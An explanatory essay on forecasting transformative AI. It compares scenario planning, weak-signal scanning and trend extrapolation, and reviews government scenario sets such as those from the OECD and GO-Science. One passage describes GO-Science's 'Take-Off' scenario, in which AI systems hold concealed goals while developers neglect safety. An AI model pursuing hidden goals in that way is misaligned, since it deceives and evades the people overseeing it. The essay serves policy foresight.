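# Scenarios, weak signals and trend lines as ways of anticipating transformative AI

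## What do scenarios, weak signals and trend lines each claim to tell us about transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The term covers a range of possible systems, and nobody knows when or whether one will arrive. People try to anticipate it in roughly three ways. Some write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible, but not necessarily probable, futures. Some search for weak signals, which are early, incomplete and ambiguous signs of a change that may later become large. Others extrapolate trends by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. People who use these methods disagree about dates and about what a good answer would look like.

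### What there is to anticipate

Karnofsky (2016) set out the definition for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted a term based on effects, so that a system lacking many human abilities could still count if, for example, it sped up science enough. Because "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which an AI system can satisfy in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016, for roughly what it would cost to employ people. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

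Three years later, Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. One reason is that others use the same word for smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort the uses into three levels, all involving change that is practically irreversible. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war; plain "transformative" AI would change most of life, as electricity did; and "radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky uses the term in the last sense. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, chose a narrower economic test, AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, and noted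 that the field had no agreed threshold.

Two forecasters who agree on the definition can still be forecasting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the human researchers checked, separate three targets:

- a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it
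- people deploy it in widely used products and workflows
- society begins to change measurably, in productivity, labour markets or the balance of power.

So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. How long the gaps last is itself uncertain. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector trailed the first use of electricity by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. (Users are deployment, of course. They aren't yet productivity.)

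It is easy to confuse one forecasting target with another. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee define transformative AI by replacement, which is a matter of deployment, but they asked attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 when it would be *feasible* for AI to do a given share of paid human tasks, which is a matter of capability. The median answer for 90% of tasks was 25 years. In a later survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Deployment time may explain some of that 69-year gap, but some of it is probably due to wording, since respondents to an earlier survey gave answers 75 years apart to a similar pair of questions that were meant to be logically equivalent.

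### One development, three methods

AI systems that do AI research make a good test case because they could create a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research, which yields better AI. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI accelerates AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains.

Trend extrapolation starts with an indicator, a variable that has past data and bears on the thing to be forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic success, which comes from chess. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. When a quantity *y* grows by a constant factor, its logarithm follows a straight line, log *y* = *a* +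 *bt*, and *y* doubles every (log 2)/*b* units of time *t*. The forecast holds as long as *b* stays the same.

General AI had no accepted rating scale like the one for chess, and in 2016 Karnofsky found little worth extrapolating. The most relevant work he knew of estimated when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain, but those estimates had very limited bearing on what AI would be able to do.

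Two measures have since partly filled the gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. METR's researchers collect human completion times for a set of mostly software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of success against task length. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, the field's standard tests, into a single score. Epoch estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models jointly, so that models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale. Both measures cover capability, but not whether anyone uses the model or how that use affects the economy.

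To estimate when AI could do AI research, a forecaster might extend the time-horizon trend until it reaches projects that take a person several weeks. The resulting date depends on the assumption that a system that can finish software tasks of that length can also do research.

The idea of looking for weak signals comes from the strategist Igor Ansoff and the oil crisis of the 1970s. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms caught by the crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, though commentators had blamed earlier corporate surprises on the lack of them. He proposed attending to information while it is still vague. He described a scale of knowledge that runs from sensing that something may happen to knowing its concrete outcomes, and a manager who waits until the outcomes are known has usually waited too long.

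It is hard to define what makes a signal weak. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, collected 68 descriptions from the literature and concluded that weakness is distance from the observer's frame of reference, so it depends on both the signal and the observer. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft dismissed the first iPhone at its launch as too expensive because he did not know of the subscription model that would pay for it. The information was public, but he lacked the frame of reference to interpret it.

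In February 2026 OpenAI described its new model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". This was probably old news to someone inside a laboratory, but it might have been a very weak signal to a labour economist, because "instrumental" could cover anything from fixing bugs to choosing the experiments. Horizon scanning means searching for such items in an organised way, then sorting and interpreting them. The Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* presents it to British officials as a systematic way to detect signs of change early. Scanners can also decide beforehand to watch for a "canary", a milestone chosen because several later AI advances depend on it. A plausible canary for AI research would be a system that reliably reproduces published experiments from the papers alone.

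Scenario writers would ask how the same development could play out. The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) describes scenarios as accounts of what the future might be like. One scenario could be that AI takes over nearly the whole process of AI research, and years of progress happen in a short time. Another could be that AI writes most of the code while people still choose the questions and wait for scarce computers, so progress continues at about its old pace. Scenario enumeration is more ambitious, because it tries to build a set of scenarios that covers the futures that matter. It is easy to leave one out. For example, the RAND review largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue, and Sarma and colleagues say that they do not develop the alternative of a long stagnation.

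Scenarios are easier to check when their writers also name signposts, which are observable events that would be evidence for one scenario over others. Sarma and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that planners would have to revise the assumptions behind the slower scenarios if AI systems came to automate more than half of AI research.

### Whether progress runs smoothly

Which method gives better warning is a separate question from whether AI progress runs smoothly, though people tend to argue about both at once. Whether progress runs smoothly is a fact about the world, and would be even if nobody made forecasts. But which method gives better warning depends a good deal on how smooth progress is.

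Progress can depart from a trend in two ways. A bend is a lasting change in the rate of progress, upward or downward. A break is a sudden jump in the level of a measure, far off its earlier trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some measure of AI doubles every six months and needs ten more doublings to reach a level we care about. If the trend holds, that will take five years. If the doubling time shortens to four months, it will take 40 months. If the doubling time stays at six months but the measure jumps eightfold overnight, only seven doublings remain, which will take 42 months. The last two arrival dates are nearly the same, but only the bend appears gradually in the data. Each new measurement lands a little further above the old trend line, so a forecaster who keeps refitting the curve can catch up. The measurements made before a break give no sign that it is coming.

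Extrapolation fails when a trend breaks. A weak signal can help only if the break leaves early traces outside the measured series, such as in a laboratory's hiring or in an odd result that few people read. A scenario can help even without such traces, provided that someone imagined the break and someone else took it seriously. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise the possibility that discontinuous technical progress could bring radical transformation without any smaller transformations beforehand as a warning, and they call the question underexplored.

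Advocates of weak signals and scenarios stress this weakness of trend lines. The management handbook *Weak Signals for Strategic Intelligence* contrasts radar with a rear-view mirror, and says that forecasting techniques may be entirely unsuitable when the environment changes quickly and discontinuously. Sarma and colleagues suggest that scenarios, simulations and even science fiction may be especially useful for thinking about breaks from trend, and mention that novelists explored cyberspace and social media before either existed. I don't dismiss these examples, but they are all successes, and to judge fiction as a warning system we would also have to count the futures novelists explored that never happened.

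A dramatic event doesn't have to break a trend. Kasparov's defeat was startling, but it fell on a trend line that had been rising for three decades.

By these definitions, the industrial revolution was a bend in the trend, because economic growth sped up and stayed faster. If transformative AI means something comparable, its arrival would also be a departure from the economic trend, and extending past growth in output would not predict it. A forecaster who trusts trend lines therefore has to extrapolate capability instead, and needs a separate theory of how capability leads to deployment and deployment to social change.

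### What "anticipates better" could mean

There are at least four standards on which one method could beat another.

If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. A common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so a 10% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event occurs. This method works well for questions that resolve often, but badly for transformative AI. Karnofsky put at least 10% on transformative AI within twenty years of 2016, and we can learn little about his calibration from one such forecast, whichever way it resolves.

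Ansoff wanted **fewer surprises**. One can test for this by counting how many of the developments that mattered were on somebody's list beforehand. People could game this test by listing everything they can think of, so the length of a list has to count against it.

The value of a longer warning depends on how the time between a clear alarm and the event compares with the time needed to respond. Two years is plenty of time to change a company's security rules but very little to retrain a workforce. Any assessment of warnings should also count false alarms.

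The test of **better preparation** is whether people made decisions that held up. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to contingency planning in defence, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This may be the most important standard, but it is the hardest to test, because one has to know what the same people would have done without the exercise.

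A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 5% may still leave an agency without a plan, and a far-fetched scenario may prompt a cheap precaution that helps in a quite different crisis.

Many people in the scenario and weak-signal traditions do not ask to be judged on how accurately they predict. *Horizon scanning tools for an uncertain future* (2014), which introduced a British government toolkit that more than 200 futures practitioners had helped to build, says that scenarios and similar tools support robust decisions but that none of them allows perfect prediction. This is a small concession, since no method does. *The Futures Toolkit* itself calls futures thinking as much an art as a science. On weak signals, van Veen and Ortt report that the early strategy scholars aimed to prevent surprise through wider awareness of emerging developments,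 not to improve prediction. A 2026 article on Ansoff's legacy is titled *Preparation Not Prediction*.

The methods are similar enough to compare. Preparation takes money and attention, and nobody can prepare for everything, so a planner who presents four scenarios to a minister has already judged that these four deserve more of the minister's time than others do. That judgment is a claim about the world, even if the planner assigns no probabilities. If the future resembles none of the four, the exercise has done badly by its own standard of preparing people, unless the plans happen to work anyway.

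Analysts can also use likelihood ratios to weigh weak signals, signposts and new points on a trend line in the same way. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose an analyst gives the fast feedback loop a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then reads a laboratory's boast about its self-improving model. If such boasts are 1.5 times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, she should raise her estimate to about 27%. A signpost ten times as likely in the fast world would instead raise it from 20% to about 71%. Somebody has to supply the ratios, though, and for weak signals they will often be guesses.

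The most direct comparison is a back-test, which scores a method on past events using only what was known before them. Researchers pick a date, gather the scenarios, scans and extrapolations published by then, and judge how useful each would have been to a reader who had to act. The cut-off needs to be strict, especially for weak signals, because anyone who knows the outcome can go back and find early traces of it.

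## How is a set of scenarios built, and can it cover the futures that matter?

*Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) traces the first codified scenario methods to the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known scenario writer, and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) still uses this definition. "AI does all AI research by 2035" isn't yet a scenario in this sense, because it lacks an account of how the world gets there.

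The oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s its planners wrote several scenarios, including some in which the oil-producing states restricted supply and one in which no crisis came and growth continued. When the embargo began in October 1973, Shell's managers had already worked through a disruption of that kind. Pierre Wack, who had led the work, described it in two articles in 1985. Shell's own staff wrote a good part of the later literature, which is a reason for some caution, since practitioners mostly publish their successes, as Wright and colleagues point out. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg also complained that anyone who speculates about enough futures may hit on the right one.

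Two other schools, the French *La Prospective* and probabilistic modified trends, use quantitative models to look for the most probable scenarios. In the Shell tradition, called intuitive logics, a group of managers sets probability aside and explores the limits of what could happen.

### Eight stages and one question

Published versions of intuitive logics range from five steps to more than fifteen. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical version, which has eight. An imaginary government agency can illustrate what each step does. The agency tests new AI models for dangerous abilities and has to decide how many people and computers it will need in 2030.

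1. The team agrees on a focal issue. Here it is how much AI will speed up AI research by 2030, and what this will demand of a testing agency.
2. Participants collect driving forces, the outside factors that bear on the issue, often with a checklist of politics, economics, society, technology, environment and law. They might name the supply of chips, the quality of AI-written code, commercial secrecy, public anger at AI and laws on outside testing.
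3. They draw arrows from causes to effects and group the forces into clusters, each of which ends in one outcome. Better code and more chips let a laboratory run more experiments a week, so that cluster ends in the speed of AI research. Secrecy, rivalry and law end in how early outsiders can test a new model. Nobody says yet which way either will go.
4. For each cluster the team writes down the two most extreme outcomes that it still finds plausible. Research might go 1.2 times as fast as it would with people alone, or ten times. Testers might get a model six months before its release, or only afterwards.
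5. The team ranks the clusters by how uncertain they are and how much they would affect the focal issue, and keeps the top two. Public anger might drop out here, because it is very uncertain but nobody can say what it would change for a testing agency.
6. The two remaining clusters become the axes of a two-by-two matrix.
7. The team adds descriptors, short notes on what the world in each quadrant would be like.
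8. Writers turn each quadrant into a narrative that explains how its outcomes came about.

After the seventh stage the agency's matrix might look like this:

| | Testers get models six months before release | Testers get models only after release |
|---|---|---|
| Research 1.2 times as fast | A few big releases a year, and the present staff can cope | Releases are rare, but the public is using each model before any outsider has examined it |
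| Research ten times as fast | A model is out of date before the tests are finished | The agency learns from the news what a model can do |

The narrative for the bottom right quadrant could begin in 2028, when a company decides to keep its best model for its own research because a rival would learn too much from a release. By 2029 the company is using each model to help train the next, while the agency is still examining a product two generations old. Writing this narrative exposes a mistake in the matrix, because "before release" means little if the company never releases the model. The agency should instead ask for access before the company starts using the model itself. Finding mistakes like this is probably the best reason to include the eighth stage, which can otherwise seem unnecessary.

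Most of what can go wrong happens in the fourth and fifth stages. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that people judge plausibility by comparing a claim with what they have already seen, so a team that asks for "plausible" extremes will stay close to the past. They would ask for "surprising" outcomes instead, a wording that drew more extreme numbers from people in their experiment. The fifth stage then discards all but two clusters. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) presents four futures based on two dimensions, AI advancement and workforce readiness. In one of them, "Supercharged Progress", AI advances exponentially and workers are widely ready for it. Neither dimension concerns who controls the systems or whether they are safe. A writer can mention these issues in the narratives, but the matrix doesn't make the four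 futures differ on them.

### Listing every combination

General morphological analysis lets a team keep more factors. The team gives each factor a few levels, lists every combination of levels, and strikes out the self-contradictory ones.

Suppose the agency keeps six factors with three levels each. That gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, too many to write up. But the team only has to compare levels two at a time. Six factors make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels, so there are 135 judgements to make. If the team decides that two levels cannot occur together, it removes every future containing both. The other four factors can still vary, so one judgement can remove up to 3⁴ = 81 futures. The difference grows with the number of factors, and ten factors with three levels each give 59,049 combinations but only 405 judgements.

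Judging whether conditions are consistent is less mechanical than the arithmetic. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) uses the method to imagine how human technology might one day look from other stars. The researchers rated pairs of economic, political and social conditions from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). The language model Claude supplied arguments, and people made the decisions. The researchers kept only pairs rated 2 or 3. Because a rating of 1 means low consistency rather than contradiction, this removed some futures that were odd but possible, along with the impossible ones. That may be fine for many purposes, but less so when the aim is to avoid surprise.

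Pairwise checks can also fail to rule out impossible futures. For example, a country's power grid might be able to support any two of enormous training runs, AI use by the whole population, and cheap electricity for homes, but not all three. Each pair would pass the check, so the impossible combination would not be ruled out. A careful team therefore checks some triplets too.

### The cost of a single path

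Some forecasters write a single detailed scenario instead of a set. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, which follows AI month by month to systems that improve themselves. Sarma and colleagues report that proponents of this approach think critics of a scenario with concrete milestones have to name the step they don't believe. Sceptics answer, in the same report, that a scenario can be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible.

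Sceptics point out that if a path has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

But the steps in a good story are rarely independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research speeds itself up, and that each of the ten steps has a 98% chance if it does and a 62% chance if it doesn't. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the whole path now has about a 41% chance, because the same underlying cause affects every step. The 11% is right if each step has an 80% chance *given that all the earlier ones have happened*, so a critic should ask for that conditional chance. A reader also doesn't always need the whole path to come true. If a warning is useful as long as three particular steps happen, and those steps are independent, the chance that it is useful is about 51%.

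Readers and writers tend to overestimate how likely a scenario is. Wright and colleagues draw on work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to argue that people who imagine a sequence of events come to think it more likely than the probabilities of the individual events imply. Several contrasting narratives may weaken this effect, since each offers a different chain of causes.

Even in a set, each of the agency's four narratives is a long sequence of events that will almost certainly not happen as written. The quadrants, however, can cover every future if the team splits each axis in the middle, because research will be either faster or slower than, say, three times its unaided pace. This coverage is easy to achieve, but people prepare for the story, which covers only a small part of its quadrant.

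### Three sets written for governments

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) build scenarios by varying how fast AI improves. They interviewed experts, used foresight methods that included horizon scanning, and extrapolated trends to make the results more concrete. In their four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. Each has two variants, such as continued progress that stays confined to digital work. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the four. Together, the scenarios cover nearly every possibility for the pace of progress. But they differ in what AI can do, and leave open who owns it and who loses work.

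The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) chose more factors and had to leave out more combinations. It built the scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, and consulted more than 70 experts. The team took two extremes for each of five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, use and geopolitical context), which gave 32 combinations. It reduced these to 13 through morphological analysis and a related mapping of impacts, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The team left out any largely benign future, and any action by the British government, because officials needed problems to test policies on.

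GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set. It separates job losses from adoption, which makes six uncertainties, and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. It also adds a favourable future, "Augmented Growth", in which AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, people stay involved in most decisions, and the economy booms. The set contains five of the 15,625 (5⁶) profiles that six five-point scales allow.

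Some of the missing profiles matter. AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks only in the "Take-Off" scenario, where the systems have concealed goals and developers have neglected safety in a race. The first set included a scenario with the top score for capability and 4 out of 5 for safety, but GO-Science lowered the safety score to 1 when it merged that scenario with another in the update. GO-Science says the new score fits the scenario's themes better, and it may well be right. But a department can no longer use the set to test its plans against extremely capable AI that stays under control. GO-Science notes another gap itself. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, but it accepts that very capable AI could see low adoption.

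The two institutions also disagree about how slow progress could be. Even the lowest capability score in the British update describes systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, whereas Hobbs and colleagues consider a plateau at roughly the level of October 2025 plausible. Timing explains part of the difference, since AI may already have passed that plateau. GO-Science cites METR's estimate that by February 2026 the best models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. But progress could still stall later, and none of the British scenarios covers that.

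Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, produced a third set of scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They started with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team ruled out some pairs and triplets of answers, grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives, and ended with five scenarios that have two endings each. They considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, and the other two institutions don't assign them either.

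The Centre for Future Generations explains several of its deletions, so readers can check them. One removes a logical conflict. If some developer is a year ahead of everyone else, and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, then the front-runner is presumably an international project, which needs an international agreement. The team therefore deleted the version without an agreement. (A Chinese company with a year's lead would arguably fit as well, but the deletion removed that case too.) Another deletion is a forecast about governments. The team ruled out an escalating state-led race between the United States and China unless AI can already automate AI research, because it thought governments would not otherwise give AI that kind of priority. The team also dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exist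 without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small.

That last deletion is a reasonable choice for readers in government, but it means that the team didn't necessarily consider an omitted future improbable.

### The futures nobody listed

Morphological analysis makes some omissions visible, because a deleted combination remains in the grid and a critic can argue for restoring it. Outside reviewers did something similar for the Centre for Future Generations. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. The reviewers suggested that a long, tense standoff was also possible, and the scenario now includes both endings. But a grid doesn't show outcomes beyond the extremes the team chose, or factors that nobody named.

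The economist G. L. S. Shackle argued in 1949 that no decision-maker can have a complete list of future states. He thought this also undermined the use of probabilities. Someone who gives four scenarios 25% each and then thinks of a fifth has to take probability away from the others, though she has learned nothing new about them. Shackle proposed that people instead rate how strongly they disbelieve each outcome, because those ratings need not change when the list grows. Wright and colleagues present this as a theoretical basis for intuitive logics, which otherwise has little theory behind it.

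Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick suggested a different fix in 1981, adding a category for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. The four named futures might then share 85%, with 15% for "other". This is more honest than treating the list as complete, and a large "other" is a reason to keep some money uncommitted. But Derbyshire and colleagues object that people who know they have overlooked something can still be surprised by it. Nobody can know which specialists to hire for "other". Derbyshire's group wants analysts to move as many possibilities as they can from "other" to the list.

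Computers can generate more scenarios than the three to five that a workshop would write. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program that generates them from a model of who can do what to whom. Six countries form 15 pairs, each at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing at most five events, the program found eight narratives with wars between five of the pairs, including all three wars that broke out among the six countries over the next five years. That is impressive for so short a list, though the researchers published the model after the wars had begun, and hindsight may have influenced its rules. In a second test, on shipping, the program found both the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Such a program can find only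 outcomes that its model can represent.

Scenario planners reply that they never needed a complete list. GO-Science says that its scenarios aren't exhaustive and that the real future will combine elements of several. Wright and colleagues describe the aim as a robust strategy that performs acceptably whatever happens, often because it includes spare resources and contracts that can be ended early. The invented agency might arrange to borrow testers and rent computers at short notice. This would help in at least three of its four scenarios, and also if a foreign laboratory unexpectedly released a dangerous model, which none of the four includes.

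The reply works when an unlisted future requires the same preparations as a listed one. For example, many different emergencies require spare staff. But if planners count every outcome as a mixture of their scenarios, no outcome could show that the set had missed something. The reply also fails when the unlisted future breaks an assumption that all the scenarios share. In each of the agency's four futures, a handful of known companies build the most advanced models, and the agency negotiates with them. If the best models came from a loose network of anonymous developers, spare testers would be of some use, but every plan for early access would be worthless.

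Planners can look for this weakness by asking what all the futures in a set have in common. In all five of GO-Science's updated scenarios, AI is substantially better in 2030 than in 2026, so a policy that does well in every one has still not been tested against a stall in AI progress.

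## How are weak signals found, and how are they told from noise?

A team that writes scenarios can only combine the factors it has thought of. People who look for weak signals start with unusual events that have already happened, and hope that a few of them point to a factor nobody had listed. Such events are easy to find, but most turn out not to matter, and the few that do look much like the rest at first.

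### Acting on half-knowledge

Planners usually start with a decision and look for the information it needs. Ansoff instead asked which decisions a firm could already make with the information it had. His scale of knowledge has five stages, which Arnold (1981) lists in *Strategische Unternehmensführung und das Konzept der "Schwachen Signale"*, a critical article based on a parallel paper that Ansoff published in 1976. Managers first have a vague sense of a threat or opportunity. They then learn where it is coming from, what concrete form it will take and how they could respond, and finally they get a clear view of its consequences.

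Ansoff proposed three kinds of response, which are staying alert, becoming more flexible and acting directly on the threat. A firm can aim each of them at the outside world or at its own organisation, which makes six. The imaginary testing agency might apply the idea like this:

| What the agency knows | What it can already do |
|---|---|
| Something is changing in how laboratories work | Read more widely, and ask staff what has surprised them lately |
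| The source is AI that writes research code | Ask laboratories for regular figures on its use |
| Laboratories will use new models internally for months before release | Hire testers on short contracts, and draft rules on access to unreleased models |
| There are three workable kinds of access agreement | Choose one and start negotiating |
| The costs and effects of that agreement are predictable | Commit the full budget |

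A false alarm in the top row wastes some reading time, while one in the bottom row could waste a year's funding. Ansoff's scheme is attractive mainly because this difference lets people respond to information that will usually turn out to be wrong.

Arnold objected that Ansoff assumed people can in principle foresee sudden changes, but then conceded that even the best efforts don't rule out surprise. He also objected that Ansoff gave no way to estimate how much time remains between a signal and the event, which a manager needs to know before deciding to wait for better information. Finally, he called the scheme circular, because Ansoff's advice on the vaguest signals is to monitor the environment, which is how the firm was supposed to find signals in the first place. The charge of circularity seems too harsh, since an agency that moves from general reading to asking laboratories for figures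 has done something new.

Arnold's most serious objection is about hindsight, which is also why back-tests need a strict cut-off. Ansoff illustrated his scheme with historical cases, and if people can recognise weak signals only afterwards, an early-warning system built on them will warn too late. The only good answer is to write signals down before anyone knows the outcome.

### Where signals get lost

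Many signals never reach the person who could act on them. In *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) describe three filters from Ansoff's later work.

The surveillance filter is the set of methods and sources an organisation uses to collect information. Most managers look in familiar places. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* gives the examples of IBM, which failed to anticipate the personal computer, and General Electric, Philips and Sylvania, which were slow to see how LEDs would change lighting.

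Information that gets through then has to pass the mentality filter, which is what people already believe about how their world works. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023) argue in *Building Hyper-Awareness* that many organisations scan for weak signals but most dismiss what they find as anomalies.

The power filter applies to signals that someone has already understood. Managers who would lose importance if the change were real ignore the information or delay it.

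All three could operate in the testing agency. Its scanners might read journals and company announcements but not the forums where programmers complain about their tools. A senior analyst who has seen many exaggerated claims about AI might dismiss a real advance as another one. And the head of pre-release testing has little reason to tell the minister that laboratories may soon stop releasing their best models. A wider reading list helps with only the first of these problems.

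According to Ilmola and Kuusi, new technologies get past the filters in two phases. At first, a few enthusiasts work on an idea without their managers' full knowledge, because the managers would not fund it. If the idea shows promise, opinion in the field changes fairly quickly and everyone joins in. An outsider who relies on official research plans will therefore see little until the second phase.

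Scholars don't agree on what a weak signal is. Holopainen and Toivonen write in *Weak signals* that Ansoff's concept originally lacked an accurate definition. Ilmola and Kuusi borrow theirs from the French futurist Michel Godet, who defines a weak signal as a factor of change that is hardly perceptible now but *will* become a strong trend. Under that definition, an oddity that comes to nothing was never a weak signal, so there can be no false alarms, and nobody can apply the definition in advance. *Weak signals from the future* (2025), a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, uses a definition by Elina Hiltunen that works better for anyone who wants to track how often weak signals prove right. She defines a weak signal as something that has already happened, seems strange or even ridiculous to the observer, and can be interpreted as a sign of a bigger change.

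In *Contextualising weak signals*, Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020) object to describing a signal as an embryo that grows step by step into a trend, because this leaves out the position of the person who perceives the signal. One scanner's weak signal can already be familiar to another, so a scanning team should record whose expectations each item contradicts.

### Experts, word counts and language models

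The oldest way to find weak signals is to ask people. In Sitra's method, a team prepares by defining its topic and choosing participants, then scans a range of sources, and then interprets what it finds. To interpret a signal, Sitra suggests asking what would happen to the organisation's plans if the signal became mainstream.

Ilmola and Kuusi studied such an exercise at a global energy company that was looking for new ways to grow. In April and May 2004, the company invited all staff above a certain level of expertise to enter recent changes they had noticed into a web tool. The tool removed the names and sent each participant 40 randomly chosen observations to rate for relevance. Anonymity presumably weakens the power filter, since raters don't know whether an unwelcome observation came from a director or a trainee.

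Ilmola and Kuusi describe filters by width, meaning how varied a range of signals they let through, and depth, meaning how thoroughly people analyse those signals. Wide filters also let in more noise. Ilmola and Kuusi expected open questions to increase width, and several rounds of argument to increase depth. Group discussion should add depth but reduce width, because people who talk to each other move towards a shared view. This suggests collecting individuals' observations before discussing them. Ilmola and Kuusi also report that the aims and method of a scan strongly affect its results, so two competent teams could scan the same world and produce quite different lists.

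Text mining replaces some of the readers with counts. The best-known version comes from Yoon (2012), in *Detecting weak signals for long-term business opportunities using text mining of Web news*, who tried it on news about solar cells. For each keyword and each period *j* out of *n*, Yoon calculates two numbers:

- visibility = (*T*/*N*) × (1 − *w*(*n* − *j*))
- diffusion = (*D*/*N*) × (1 − *w*(*n* − *j*))

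*T* is how often the keyword occurs in that period, *D* is the number of articles that contain it, and *N* is the total number of articles. The weight *w*, for example 0.05, makes older periods count less. Yoon then compares each keyword's average frequency with its average growth rate. Rare keywords that are growing fast on both measures are candidate weak signals, and frequent ones that are growing fast are strong signals.

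Suppose the testing agency collects 1,000 articles on AI in the first year, 1,250 in the second and 2,000 in the third. The phrase "automated replication" occurs 4, 10 and 32 times. With *w* = 0.05, its visibility is 0.004 × 0.90 = 0.0036 in the first year and 0.016 × 1 = 0.016 in the third. It grows by a factor of 4.4 in two years, or about 111% a year. If the phrase appears in 3 articles in the first year and 24 in the third, its diffusion grows at the same rate, so it goes on the list. "Chatbot" occurs 900 times in the first year and 2,000 times in the third, but it counts only as a common word because its visibility grows by just 11% a year.

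Diffusion matters when one writer repeats a phrase many times. If all 32 mentions of "automated replication" came from 3 articles, its visibility would be the same, but its diffusion would fall by about a quarter each year.

In this example, the time weight makes a word with a constant share of the news appear to grow by about 5% a year. It affects every keyword in the same way, so it doesn't change which ones grow fastest.

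Counting has two bigger problems. It can only find changes that already have a name, and people often describe the same change in different words at first. Small counts also vary by chance. If a phrase averages a steady four mentions a year, and each mention is independent of the others, it will reach ten or more in about 0.8% of years. An agency that tracks 10,000 such phrases should expect about 80 of them to reach ten or more each year by chance alone. Real mentions are not independent, since journalists copy each other, so the true number is probably higher.

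Language models could help with the naming problem because they can match passages that describe the same development in different words. A scanner can give a model thousands of documents and the agency's current assumptions, and ask it to list the passages that conflict with those assumptions. People then check the list against the original documents.

Evidence on whether machines improve scanning is thin and so far not very encouraging. For *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, Venugopal (2025) ran two case studies, one of them with students, and interviewed foresight experts. The machine learning included topic modelling, an older technique that groups words which tend to occur together, and the sources included academic papers, Twitter and websites. Machine learning did not seem to improve the detection of weak signals. Experts tended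 to know what it found already, though novices seemed to get some value from it. The filters remained, and machine learning seemed to amplify them.

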